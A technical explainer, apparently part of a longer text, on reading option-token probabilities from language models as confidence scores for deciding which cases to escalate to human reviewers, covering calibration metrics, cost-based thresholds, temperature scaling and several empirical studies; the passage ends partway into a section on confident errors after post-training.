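# Option-token probabilities as confidence signals for deferring to human overseers

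## How option-token probabilities are read and turned into a decision to escalate

An option-token probability is the probability that a language model gives to the symbol for one of several fixed answers, such as the letter "A". Language models are programs that predict text, and people now use them for many tasks with a short list of permitted answers, such as passing or failing an essay or sorting an email into one of five folders. The model computes a probability for every possible next symbol before it produces one, so obtaining the option-token probability takes almost no extra computation. Software can use this probability for triage, accepting the model's answer when the probability is high and sending the other cases to a person.

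In content moderation, a company might show a model a new post and ask it to choose between "(A) flag" and "(B) do not flag", the same choice that Hu (2026) gave to models in *Safety-Flag*, a benchmark for automated moderators. The model might give A a probability of 0.91 for one post and 0.58 for the next, and answer "flag" both times. A rule such as "below 0.7, ask a moderator" lets the first flag stand and puts the second post in a queue for human review. Sending a case to a human is called escalation. Abstention is broader and means withholding an answer, whether or not a human then takes the case. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, describe Facebook and other platforms as working in a similar way, with an algorithm filtering out easily detectable content and human moderators screening the rest.

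The rule takes one line of code, but the 0.58 is harder to interpret and can be computed in more than one way.

### Logits, softmax and letter mass

Language models work on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or single letters. For a given text, the model computes one number for each token in its vocabulary, and a higher number means a likelier continuation. These numbers are logits. They can be negative and they do not sum to anything in particular, so a function named softmax converts them into probabilities:

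$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the terms sum to 1. Only the differences between logits matter, so adding 2 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

To get a model's confidence on a multiple-choice question, software puts the question and its lettered options into the prompt and reads the logits of the option letters at the position where the answer letter belongs. He, Cui and colleagues (2023) describe this procedure in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*. It is simplest when each letter is exactly one token. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) report in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* that this holds for the letters A to J in all five of their main models.

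Suppose a question has four options and the logits of A, B, C and D are 5.0, 3.6, 2.0 and 1.0. Their exponentials are 148.4, 36.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 195.1. Dividing each exponential by that total gives probabilities of 0.76 for A, 0.19 for B, 0.04 for C and 0.01 for D. The model's answer is A, with a confidence of 0.76.

That calculation leaves out the rest of the vocabulary. The reply could also have begun with "The", "Let", or a line break. If the exponentials for all those other tokens add up to 130, the full total is 325, and the raw probability of A is only 0.46. The probabilities of the four letters add up to 0.60. This sum is the letter mass, the share of the model's next-token probability that falls on the allowed letters. Dividing the raw probability by the letter mass, 0.46 / 0.60, gives the rescaled probability of 0.76 (using unrounded values).

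The raw probability of an option letter reflects both answer uncertainty (which option is right) and format uncertainty (whether the reply starts with a letter at all). He and colleagues write the probability of a reply as the product of these two factors, and rescaling removes the second. This matters a good deal for base models, which have learned only to predict text. Without worked examples in the prompt, the base models that He and colleagues tested put little probability on any letter, so their raw confidence was low for reasons unrelated to the question. If the options have the form "(A)", much of the format uncertainty is in whether the model produces the opening bracket, so a letter probability read just after the bracket already reflects mostly the choice among answers.

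The choice between raw and rescaled probabilities can greatly change the measured calibration error. Karmakar and Chatterjee ran five instruction-following models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on five benchmarks with five prompt variants each. For all 125 combinations, they computed the expected calibration error from both raw and rescaled probabilities. This error is an average gap between confidence and accuracy, defined exactly in the section on calibration below. The two results differed by 0.149 on average. The most extreme case was Mistral-7B classifying the sentiment of short film reviews, where the error was 0.891 with raw probabilities and 0.066 with rescaled ones, for the same answers. Some of the average difference came from their own scoring code, which used different rules to find the predicted letter and to mark it. With a single rule, the average difference fell to 0.114, which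 is still large. They recommend the rescaled form, mainly because it allows comparison between studies.

Rescaling hides the letter mass, which is the total probability the model gave to the option letters. A rescaled confidence of 0.76 looks the same whether the letter mass was 0.99 or 0.05, though at 0.05 the model would rarely have started its reply with an option letter. It therefore makes sense to record the letter mass next to the confidence. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) used it to compare four prompts. They looked for the prompt that led the model to put the most probability on the answer labels, which they treated as a rough sign that it had understood the task.

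Many commercial interfaces return probabilities only for the 20 or so most likely tokens, so an answer letter can be missing from the list. Suppose the list has "A" at 0.02 and no "B". Rescaling over only the listed letters gives A a confidence of 1.00. But B could have nearly as much probability as the last token on the list, and if that was 0.01, the confidence in A may have been about 0.67. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026), which uses letter probabilities to simulate survey answers, shares the leftover probability among the missing letters up to a cap, and treats all options as equally likely when no usable letter probability is returned. For escalation, this uniform fallback is cautious because a low, even spread sends the case to a human, whereas dropping the missing letters can overstate confidence and keep a case from being escalated.

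### The price of a mistake and the price of a review

Where should the threshold be? Assume that a wrong answer costs 10, in whatever unit, that a human review costs 3, and that the reviewer is always right. If the model's answer is correct with probability $p$, then acting on it has an expected cost of $10(1-p)$. A review costs 3 every time. Review is the cheaper choice when

$$10(1-p) > 3, \quad\text{that is, when } p < 0.7.$$

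The four-option question above, with its confidence of 0.76, stays with the model at an expected cost of 2.4.

Now introduce a common correction. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one fitted number, the temperature $T$, before the softmax. A $T$ above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. With $T = 2.5$ the four logits become 2.0, 1.44, 0.8 and 0.4, and the probability of A drops to 0.48. The expected cost of acting is now 5.2, and the rule escalates. The question has not changed and neither has the model's answer, but the two readings lead to opposite decisions. Nothing in the logits themselves settles which reading to trust. (The raw probability of 0.46 would also have sent the case to a human, but because of doubt about the reply's format.)

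The rule is much older than language models and is usually credited to Chow (1970), whose *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* describes an optimal rule for rejecting inputs in pattern recognition and shows how the error rate follows from the rejection rate. In the usual notation, an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection a loss of $c$, and Mozannar and Sontag summarise the result as predicting only when one is $1-c$ confident. In the moderation example $c = 3/10$, so the threshold is 0.7. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, derive the same kind of rule from rewards. A correct answer scores $1-\tau$, a wrong one $-\tau$ and an abstention zero, so answering has an expected score of $p-\tau$, which is positive only when $p$ exceeds $\tau$. At $\tau = 0.85$, a correct answer earns 0.15 and a mistake loses 0.85.

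With only two options, the larger probability is always at least 0.5, so the rule never sends a case to a human if a review costs more than half as much as an error. The exact probability matters only near the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of $c = 0.2$, where the threshold is 0.8 and the decision is the same whether the true probability is above 0.88 or above 0.96.

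A single threshold also treats all mistakes as equally serious, and moderators would rarely agree with that. Suppose a missed harmful post has a loss of 20, a wrongly flagged harmless one has a loss of 5, and a review still has a loss of 3. If $P$ is the probability that the post is harmful, taken from the same two option-token probabilities, then the expected loss is $20P$ for leaving it up and $5(1-P)$ for flagging it. Review is the best choice when $P$ is between 0.15 and 0.40, so the range sent to humans is no longer centred on 0.5. At 0.45 the best choice is to flag the post without review, even though "do not flag" is the model's more probable answer.

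Real reviewers also make mistakes. If the reviewer is right with probability $q$, the expected loss from escalating is $3 + 10(1-q)$, and the rule becomes to escalate when $p < q - 0.3$. The threshold falls to 0.65 for a reviewer who is right 95% of the time and to 0.45 for one who is right 75% of the time, in which case even the reading of 0.48 is not escalated. Mozannar and Sontag proved the version in which the only loss from a review is the reviewer's errors, where the rule is to defer when the model's confidence is at or below the expert's chance of being right. *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (2023) describes this as a generalised form of Chow's rule. An infallible reviewer whose review adds 0.3 of the loss from an error gives the same threshold as a reviewer who adds no such loss but is wrong 30% of the time.

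The human's accuracy, $q$, varies by case, because a human may know things the model cannot see, such as the history between two users. It can also change over time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) replaces the fixed accuracy with one that depends on both the case and the moment. The optimal rule keeps its form, but the threshold moves. For example, sending a queue to a moderator may be worthwhile in the morning but not at night, when the moderator is tired.

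Mozannar and Sontag also object to treating the two confidences separately during training. In their toy example, the data has two groups, and the expert is perfect on the larger one. A simple classifier trained to fit both groups does badly on both. It would do better if trained to fit only the group that the expert does not cover. A company that rents a finished model and can only choose a threshold cannot train it this way, so comparing $p$ with $q$ is about the best it can do.

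### Calibration

This arithmetic treats the model's confidence as its true chance of being right, a property called calibration. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define it to mean that among all predictions with confidence $p$, a fraction $p$ should be correct. Of 100 answers with confidence 0.8, for example, 80 should be right. They found that large image classifiers of the time were more accurate than older networks, but their average confidence was well above their accuracy.

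The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps with weights for bin size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\bigr|$$

where $n_m$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$ and $N$ the total. A small invented example will serve for this measure and the ones that follow. Ten posts each received an A-or-B answer, and the table lists them from most to least confident. Its third column gives the confidence after temperature scaling with $T = 2.5$, and its last column the error rate if the model keeps that post and all the posts above it.

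| Post | Confidence | After T = 2.5 | Answer | Error rate so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.86 | right | 0 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.80 | right | 0 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.76 | right | 0 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.74 | wrong | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.71 | right | 0.20 |
| 6 | 0.84 | 0.66 | right | 0.17 |
| 7 | 0.78 | 0.62 | right | 0.14 |
| 8 | 0.71 | 0.59 | wrong | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.66 | 0.57 | right | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.52 | wrong | 0.30 |

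Put the top five posts in one bin and the bottom five in another. In the top bin the average confidence is 0.95 and the accuracy 0.80; in the bottom bin the figures are 0.71 and 0.60. The ECE is about 0.13. After scaling, average confidence falls to 0.77 and 0.59, and the ECE to about 0.02. (Ten posts are far too few to estimate calibration in earnest.)

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that ECE depends on the choice of bins, which researchers rarely justify, and that a model can push it towards zero by always reporting its overall accuracy. A model that answers everything with confidence 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help decide which cases to escalate because it is the same for all of them. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence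 and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), is harder to game in this way. Müller and colleagues warn of a similar problem that occurs in practice. When nearly all of a model's confidences fall in a narrow range, ECE mostly reflects the model's accuracy, and it looks deceptively good if that range is close to the accuracy.

ECE is also mismatched to escalation because it averages over all confidence levels, whereas Chow's rule depends on whether the model's confidence falls on the correct side of 0.7. A model can be badly calibrated between 0.9 and 1.0 without making its escalation decisions worse, provided its answers in that range are right more than 70% of the time.

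Anyone who uses a threshold will probably have to measure calibration on their own cases. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results.

### Ranking

A review queue can also work without a fixed threshold. If a moderation team has time for only a tenth of the posts, the software can send it the tenth with the lowest confidence. Calibration then does not matter, because the software uses only the ranking. In the table, it would send post 10 whether it used the second column or the third.

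Under a fixed budget, confidence helps select answers to escalate only if wrong answers tend to have lower confidence than right ones. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures this as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The seven right and three wrong answers in the table form 21 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 16 of them, so the AUROC is 0.76. Scaling doesn't change this figure because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences.

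Coverage is the share of cases left to the model, and selective risk is the error rate on that share. With the unscaled confidences and a threshold of 0.7, eight posts stay with the model and it gets two of them wrong, so coverage is 0.8 and selective risk is 0.25. The two mistakes, posts 4 and 8, are confident errors, which are wrong answers with confidence above the threshold. With the scaled confidences and the same threshold, five posts stay with the model and it gets one wrong, so coverage is 0.5 and selective risk is 0.20.

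With the earlier costs and an infallible reviewer, the unscaled threshold produces two errors and two reviews, for a total cost of 26. The scaled threshold produces one error and five reviews, for a cost of 25. Reviewing nothing would cost 30, as would reviewing everything. If the three wrong answers ranked lowest and only those were reviewed, the cost would be 9. In this example, better calibration lowers the cost by 1, while better ranking could lower it by 16 or more. The table is invented, so the exact numbers don't matter, but they show why a calibration score alone is a poor guide to how well a review queue will work.

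Plotting selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. The area under it, AURC, summarizes the curve in one number, and lower is better. For a finite sample, AURC is roughly the average of the table's last column, which is 0.15 here. The best possible ordering of the same ten answers would give 0.06. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of identifying molecules from mass spectra, explains that escalating at random gives a flat curve at the overall error rate. In the table, that rate is 0.30.

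*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets AURC as an estimate of the expected selective risk when someone picks the target coverage at random. A moderation team that can review a tenth of its posts already knows its coverage, so it should look first at the curve at 0.9. AURC also mixes ranking with accuracy, because a model with few errors has a low curve even if it ranks them badly. Subtracting the best achievable area gives "excess AURC", which was meant to isolate the ranking but does so only partly, according to *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024).

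### What temperature scaling can and cannot repair

Guo and colleagues introduced temperature scaling as a one-parameter variant of the older Platt scaling method and found that it was often the most effective of the corrections they compared. Fitting $T$ means using a set of cases with known answers to find the value that minimises the average negative log probability of the correct option. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), for instance, used 300 development questions in most cases and tried 311 values of $T$ between 0.1 and 50.

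The correction never changes the model's answer, since dividing all the logits by the same positive number leaves the largest one largest. With two options, it also leaves the ranking of cases by confidence unchanged. The probability of A depends only on the difference between the two logits, $z = z_A - z_B$, and the confidence in the preferred answer is $1/(1+e^{-|z|/T})$. For any fixed $T$, this confidence rises with $|z|$, so the second and third columns of the table have the same order.

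With more than two options this argument fails, because confidence then depends on how many rivals the top option has as well as on how far behind they are. Compare two four-option questions:

| Logits | Confidence | After T = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, −10, −10 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 3, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.45 |

Suppose a model answers two four-option questions. The first has one likely alternative to the top answer and two very unlikely ones, while the second has three fairly unlikely alternatives. Before temperature scaling, the model is slightly more confident on the second question, so a reviewer with time for one case gets the first. Scaling with a higher temperature reverses the order, because it shifts probability from the top answer to the alternatives, and three fairly unlikely alternatives gain more in total than one likely one. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks*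 (2025) gives a similar example with three images and four classes, in which the confidence order is A, B, C without scaling, B, A, C at a temperature of 0.3, and A, C, B at 3.0.

So the common claim that temperature scaling preserves the ranking holds for "flag or do not flag" but not in general. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) accept that the reordering can bring small improvements. But in their tests on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, scaling reduced the calibration error and barely changed the distance from a perfect ordering. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced that distance more than any other method they tried. They also advise against histogram binning, which replaces every confidence in a range with one value. Binning can make the numbers more accurate on average, but it ties the cases within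 a range, so the choice of which among them to review becomes random.

Post 4 in the first table shows the limit of temperature scaling. Its answer is wrong, and at $T = 2.5$ its confidence falls from 0.93 to 0.74, which is more realistic but still above the 0.7 threshold. A temperature of 4 would bring it under the threshold, but also every right answer below it and the one just above it. No temperature would send post 4 to a human and leave posts 5, 6 and 7 with the model.

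Researchers disagree about how serious this is for language models. Some argue that option-token probabilities, rescaled and where necessary corrected with a temperature, rank cases well enough to decide which ones a human should see. Others reply that too many wrong answers have confidence close to 1, so no practical threshold will catch them. Some would instead ask the model how sure it is, or sample it several times and count how often the answers agree.

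## The case that option-token probabilities are a usable signal

The argument for using option-token probabilities to choose cases for escalation is that wrong answers tend to have lower probabilities than right ones. This can hold even if the probabilities are inaccurate. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness on Multiple-Choice* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2025) gives the example of a model whose confidence is always 0.9 when it is right and 0.8 when it is wrong. That model is badly calibrated, but escalating every answer below 0.85 would send all of its mistakes to a human and none of its correct answers.

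The signal also takes little compute to obtain, whereas sampling the answer 50 times would take roughly 50 times as much. It requires no further training, only an interface that returns token probabilities. Robotics researchers have used the same probabilities to decide when a robot should ask a person for help. A company needs some labelled cases to set its threshold, but there is evidence that a few can be enough.

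### Lettered options in base models

Much of the optimism goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which tested four Anthropic base models with 0.8, 3, 12 and 52 billion parameters. The researchers showed the models each question with its lettered options and read the probability each model gave to each letter. The questions came from BIG Bench, a large and varied collection of tasks, and from four other tests, including MMLU, which uses exam questions, and TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions.

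Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases, and improved further when the prompt contained five worked examples. The largest models were well calibrated even on LogiQA, a set of logic questions that language models of the time did badly on. Within BIG Bench, a task's calibration had no visible relation to its accuracy, so low accuracy on a task did not necessarily mean that the probabilities were misleading.

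The calibration charts include the probabilities of every option, but the calibration error uses only the top option, which makes it larger than it would be if every option counted. The top-option error is the relevant one for escalation because the threshold applies to the chosen answer.

Calibration depended on the format and was worse in BIG Bench's default, where the model has to write out the chosen answer in full. Without visible options, the probability of one answer can also be split among several wordings, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Lettered options avoid this because each one corresponds to a single token.

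When Kadavath and colleagues made a small change to MMLU, replacing the last option of each question with "none of the above", accuracy fell sharply and the probabilities for that option became much less reliable. Even the largest model chose it too rarely, and neither five nor twenty worked examples fixed this. The change can make some questions ambiguous, but the researchers judged that it made sense for the vast majority of MMLU.

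They tried this because ordinary multiple choice only requires a model to weigh concrete options against each other. A probability of 0.9 for B may mean only that B is much better than A and C, not that B is right. Anyone who adds "neither" or "unclear" to a moderation prompt to catch doubtful posts should probably test first whether the model ever picks it.

### P(True) and the first temperature repair

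Asking about one answer at a time worked better. The researchers gave the model a question and a proposed answer and asked whether the answer was "(A) True" or "(B) False". On BIG Bench questions in this form, the 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. This overconfidence matters for escalation because no human will check the most confident answers.

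A model can also be asked the same question about its own answer. It first answers freely, then receives its answer as a proposal, and the probability it gives to the "True" option is P(True). This turns an open-ended task into a two-option one but requires a second pass. Models also find it harder to judge their own answers than answers written by people. Without worked examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5. Worked examples mainly improved calibration and did less to help separate right answers from wrong ones.

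Showing the model five of its own samples before asking whether one of them was correct improved its judgement considerably on short answers, but less on code and worked mathematics. P(True) became more useful as model size increased in almost all cases. For the largest model, answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right far more often than its answers overall.

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict from the question alone whether they would answer it correctly. After training on trivia, the largest predictor had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions but only 0.606 on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage. Adding LAMBADA and other tasks to the training data raised the LAMBADA AUROC to 0.853. So a trained predictor can work well, but it may need training data from each new kind of task. Option-token probabilities are appealing partly because they need no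 such training.

These results all came from base models, which few companies would use to moderate posts. The researchers also ran what they called a quick experiment on a model after RLHF, which is training on human judgements of which reply is better. The model's probabilities looked badly miscalibrated. Dividing the logits by 2.5 largely corrected them, and the same value worked on three different tests.

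If RLHF only made the probabilities more extreme, as lowering the temperature does, it would not have changed the ranking of two-option cases. The experiment is encouraging on this point but small, and the researchers warned that more intensive training might distort the probabilities in ways that adjusting the temperature cannot correct.

### Why predicting text should produce calibration

These base models were trained to predict the next token of a text, not to have accurate confidence. Training lowers their cross-entropy loss, which for each token is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

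Suppose that on a large group of two-option questions a model gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.7, but is right only 60% of the time. Its average loss is

$$-0.6\ln 0.7 - 0.4\ln 0.3 \approx 0.696.$$

If it had given those answers 0.6 instead, the loss would have been 0.673. In general, with accuracy $a$ and confidence $q$, the loss is $-a\ln q-(1-a)\ln(1-q)$. Its slope is $(q-a)/(q(1-q))$, which is zero only at $q=a$, so the loss is lowest when confidence equals accuracy.

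The repair is simple. Whenever the confidence is 0.7, subtract 0.44 from the logit of the preferred answer, and the confidence becomes 0.6. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, argue that training on so much text should not leave such "easy wins" unclaimed. Their explanation has three steps, and only the first has a full proof:

1. A model's confidence is perfectly calibrated exactly when no correction of this kind, which depends only on how confident the model is, would lower its loss.
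2. Training has already made any correction that is easy for the model to learn. This is an assumption, though the researchers cite a proof of a weaker version.
3. The correction is easy to learn if the model can work out how likely it is to give each answer before it starts to reply. The researchers prove that a small addition to the model could then carry out the correction, but not that training would find it.

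The third step is restrictive when the reply is a sentence. To correct its confidence in "Paris", the model must estimate, before the first word, how likely it is to give Paris as its answer, however it words the reply. The step is hardly restrictive when the answer is a letter, because the probabilities of the answers are then the probabilities of the next token. Multiple choice is a special case of the theory.

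The theory also gives reasons to expect poor calibration in some cases. The proof needs a loss like cross-entropy, so it offers no guarantee after RLHF or direct preference optimization (DPO), another way of training on preferences. Written reasoning can break the third step, because a model that works through a problem often cannot predict its final answer at the start. The guarantee also covers only questions like those in the training data. The researchers name TruthfulQA as a likely exception, although the large models of 2022 were well calibrated on it when the options were lettered.

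Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 experiments, using open-ended trivia and mathematics questions and models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They sampled 50 replies to each question, grouped them by meaning and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. The results support the theory, but they measure agreement among sampled replies and don't directly measure option-token probabilities.

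Nearly all base models that answered without written reasoning were well calibrated, whether they replied in a word or a sentence. Models with further training were often miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. In one family built on Mistral-7B, the version trained with DPO was clearly worse calibrated than both the base model and a version trained only to imitate example replies. On mathematics, written reasoning made base models underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but too few of the samples agreed on it.

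Unlike the 2022 study, this one found that base models answering directly did not improve with size. The results may differ because of the measure used. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that the earlier gains were in next-token probabilities on multiple-choice questions.

The theory also explains why Guo and colleagues found image classifiers so overconfident in 2017. Developers often kept training these classifiers to reduce the number of errors, even after the loss on new images had begun to rise. Language model developers closely watch the loss on new text and stop training before it rises.

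### Fifteen chat models

Models used for moderation or grading have usually had the further training that the theory does not cover. Plaut and colleagues tested 15 such models, all from 2023 and 2024. Thirteen were open models from the Falcon, Llama, Mistral, SOLAR and Yi families, and the others were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o.

The questions came from five multiple-choice sets: ARC-Challenge (school science), HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues), MMLU, TruthfulQA and WinoGrande (working out what a word in a sentence refers to). Each model received each question in two phrasings and was told in both to answer with just the letter and a full stop. The prompts included no worked examples, and the models wrote no reasoning and always produced their most probable token.

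Software then searched the reply for the first "A.", "B." and so on, or failing that, for a bare letter or the text of an option. It recorded the highest probability at the token it found. If it found nothing, it counted the answer as wrong with zero confidence. For models that ignore the format, this makes confidence look slightly better at ranking right answers above wrong ones, but only weak models such as Falcon 7B ignored the format at all often.

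The recorded confidence was the option token's raw probability over the whole vocabulary. Most models were overconfident even by this measure, and rescaling the probabilities to sum to one across the option letters could only have raised their confidence.

The table shows seven of the models, with figures averaged over the five sets and two phrasings. The last two columns give points per 100 questions, where a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer −2 and an abstention 0.

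| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Points, always answering | Points, with abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.4% | 0.078 | 0.525 | −111.8 | −5.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 56.3% | 0.384 | 0.642 | −31.0 | −5.0 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67.1% | 0.255 | 0.597 | 1.3 | 4.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.5% | 0.221 | 0.756 | 2.5 | 27.9 |
| Llama 3.0 70B | 78.4% | 0.224 | 0.817 | 35.2 | 46.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.8% | 0.092 | 0.833 | 42.5 | 52.0 |
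| GPT-4o | 86.6% | 0.167 | 0.842 | 59.9 | 61.4 |

Across the 15 models, AUROC rose strongly with accuracy (a correlation of 0.81), while calibration error was practically unrelated to accuracy (−0.07). Falcon 7B has the lowest calibration error, but its confidence is nearly useless for choosing cases to escalate. GPT-4o has twice the calibration error, but its confidence is the best at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. Plaut and colleagues conclude that, under the training methods of the time, better models should bring better rankings but not better calibration.

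The correlation is only a rough guide for choosing a model. SOLAR 10.7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo were almost equally accurate, but their AUROCs were 0.597 and 0.756, and abstention gained SOLAR 3.4 points and GPT-3.5 Turbo 25.4. AUROC also varied by task, and was much lower on WinoGrande than on the other tasks despite similar accuracy. WinoGrande questions have two options, as does a decision about whether to flag a post.

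The abstention scores depend on a confidence threshold. If the models were calibrated, Chow's rule would set it at 2/3 for this scoring, without any data. Most of them were overconfident, so the researchers instead gave each model the threshold that scored best on 20 randomly chosen questions with known answers. Using half of all the questions worked only slightly better, while using 10 worked much worse.

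Setting the threshold takes only 20 labelled cases, which is probably the study's most attractive practical result. But the gains were uneven. Falcon 7B and Mistral 7B improved greatly but still scored below zero, the score for never answering. GPT-4o gained only 1.5 points, whereas abstaining on exactly its wrong answers would have gained it almost 27. A sample of 20 questions contains fewer than three GPT-4o mistakes on average, which may be too few to set a threshold well. A team with an accurate model probably needs more labelled cases to include enough mistakes.

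The ranking results were similar on medical exam questions. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, by Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, compared the probability of the answer token with the confidence that chatbots expressed when asked. The AUROC of the token probability ranged from 0.71 for Phi-3-Mini, a small model, to 0.87 for GPT-4o, and was higher than that of the expressed confidence in every model.

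### Does the probability measure evidence or just easiness?

Option-token probabilities could have a high AUROC while reflecting little more than question difficulty, because models answer easy questions confidently and make few mistakes on them. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, using a method that neuroscientists developed for studying confidence in animals.

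Researchers gave models simple visual choices, such as which of two patches has the higher contrast, and controlled the size of the difference. They then made many images with the same difference but different visual noise and slightly shifted positions. These images are equally hard by design, so difficulty cannot explain why a model is right on one and wrong on another. They used the gap between the two answer logits as the confidence signal, since this gap determines the rescaled probability when there are two options.

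Among equally hard images, Qwen 2.5 7B was more likely to answer correctly when the gap was larger. This held for contrast, size and shape. On the contrast task, the gap alone predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.907, compared with 0.864 for the true difference in contrast.

The stricter test was whether the gap on wrong answers shrinks as the evidence gets clearer, as it should for an observer who receives the evidence with random noise added. If the evidence for A is strong, the noise will rarely be large enough to produce the answer B, and when it is, it will usually be only just large enough, so the gap should be small. In Qwen, the gap grew with the contrast difference on right answers and shrank on wrong ones. The same pattern appeared in two Gemma models and in Gemini Flash 3, with one exception, where the gap on wrong answers stayed flat.

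The same pattern appeared when Qwen had to say which of two cities has more people. Only 62% of its answers were right, but among pairs with similar population ratios, answers with a larger gap between the option-token probabilities were still more likely to be right.

If this pattern held everywhere, mistakes on clear cases would be among the easiest to catch and escalate. But on more complex questions about blurred scenes, such as whether two groups contain the same number of objects, the gap on wrong answers did not shrink as the image became clearer, and in one case it grew. The gap still helped predict correctness after accounting for the amount of blur, adding 0.029 to 0.072 to the AUROC. Kumaran and colleagues point out that blur removes information without favouring either answer, so their theory makes no firm prediction for this task. Moderation has no agreed scale of evidence either,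 and it probably resembles the blurred scenes more than the contrast patches.

In a final experiment on the contrast task, the model could withdraw its answer and was told to do so unless the answer had at least a 60% chance of being right. Accuracy rose from 92.2% on all answers to 99.95% on those the model kept. The withdrawals closely matched a simple rule that drops the answers with the smallest gaps.

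However, the model abstained on 87.7% of the images, and 91.2% of the answers it withdrew had been right. Out of 1,000 cases, a human reviewer would have had to check 877 to catch about 77 mistakes. The model's choices followed the logit gap, but its cut-off was far stricter than the one it had been instructed to use. A company that sets its own threshold on the gap can choose a better balance between mistakes caught and cases reviewed, which is a reason to read the probability directly instead of leaving the decision to the model.

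### What the view does not claim

An option-token probability can rank cases well without behaving like a probability in every respect. If threats are against the rules, for example, coherent probabilities cannot rate "this post breaks some rule" as less likely than "this post contains a threat". *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, reports that models gave lower confidence to logically easier questions 31% of the time, and that common methods of reducing calibration error left such violations unchanged. Combining the confidences from several related moderation questions as if they were ordinary probabilities would therefore be unwise, even if each one ranks posts well.

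A threshold chosen on one set of questions may not suit another. Plaut and colleagues warn against assuming that their method works equally well on real users' requests. Base models learn by imitating human writing, and Kadavath and colleagues note that their analysis does not separate the truth from what people say. If most writers share a mistake, a model can repeat it with high confidence and still be well calibrated as a predictor of text.

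GPT-4o had the best average AUROC in the 15-model study, at 0.842. At that level, if one correct and one wrong answer are picked at random, the wrong one has the higher confidence about one time in six. AUROC does not measure how many of those wrong answers have a confidence of 0.99.

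## The case that confident errors pass any threshold

A human overseer sees only the cases that the software escalates. A wrong answer with a probability above the threshold takes effect at once, and nobody learns of it unless someone later checks the accepted cases. How well oversight works therefore depends on the errors that the software does not escalate.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 cases and gets 200 wrong. It gives a confidence of 0.99 to 100 answers, of which 20 are wrong. It gives lower confidence to the other 720 right answers, and lower still to the other 180 wrong ones. The AUROC is 0.905, higher than the best average in the study of 15 chat models. But no threshold brings the error rate below 2.4%, because escalating those 180 wrong answers still leaves 20 errors among the remaining 820. A stricter threshold raises the error rate, and if the model keeps only its 100 most confident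 answers, 20% of them are wrong.

A second model could have the same AUROC if it ranked 724 right answers highest, then all 200 wrong ones, then the last 76 right ones. It could keep 72% of the cases without an error. The two models have the same AUROC because every misordered pair counts equally, wherever on the scale it occurs.

### Near-certain errors after post-training

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted errors at the top of the confidence scale in five pairs of models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each pair consists of a base model and a post-trained version, post-training being the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The models answered 22,267 factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, which includes many obscure people and works. The answers were short, mostly names. The models always produced their most probable token,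 and the confidence of each answer was the geometric mean of its token probabilities.

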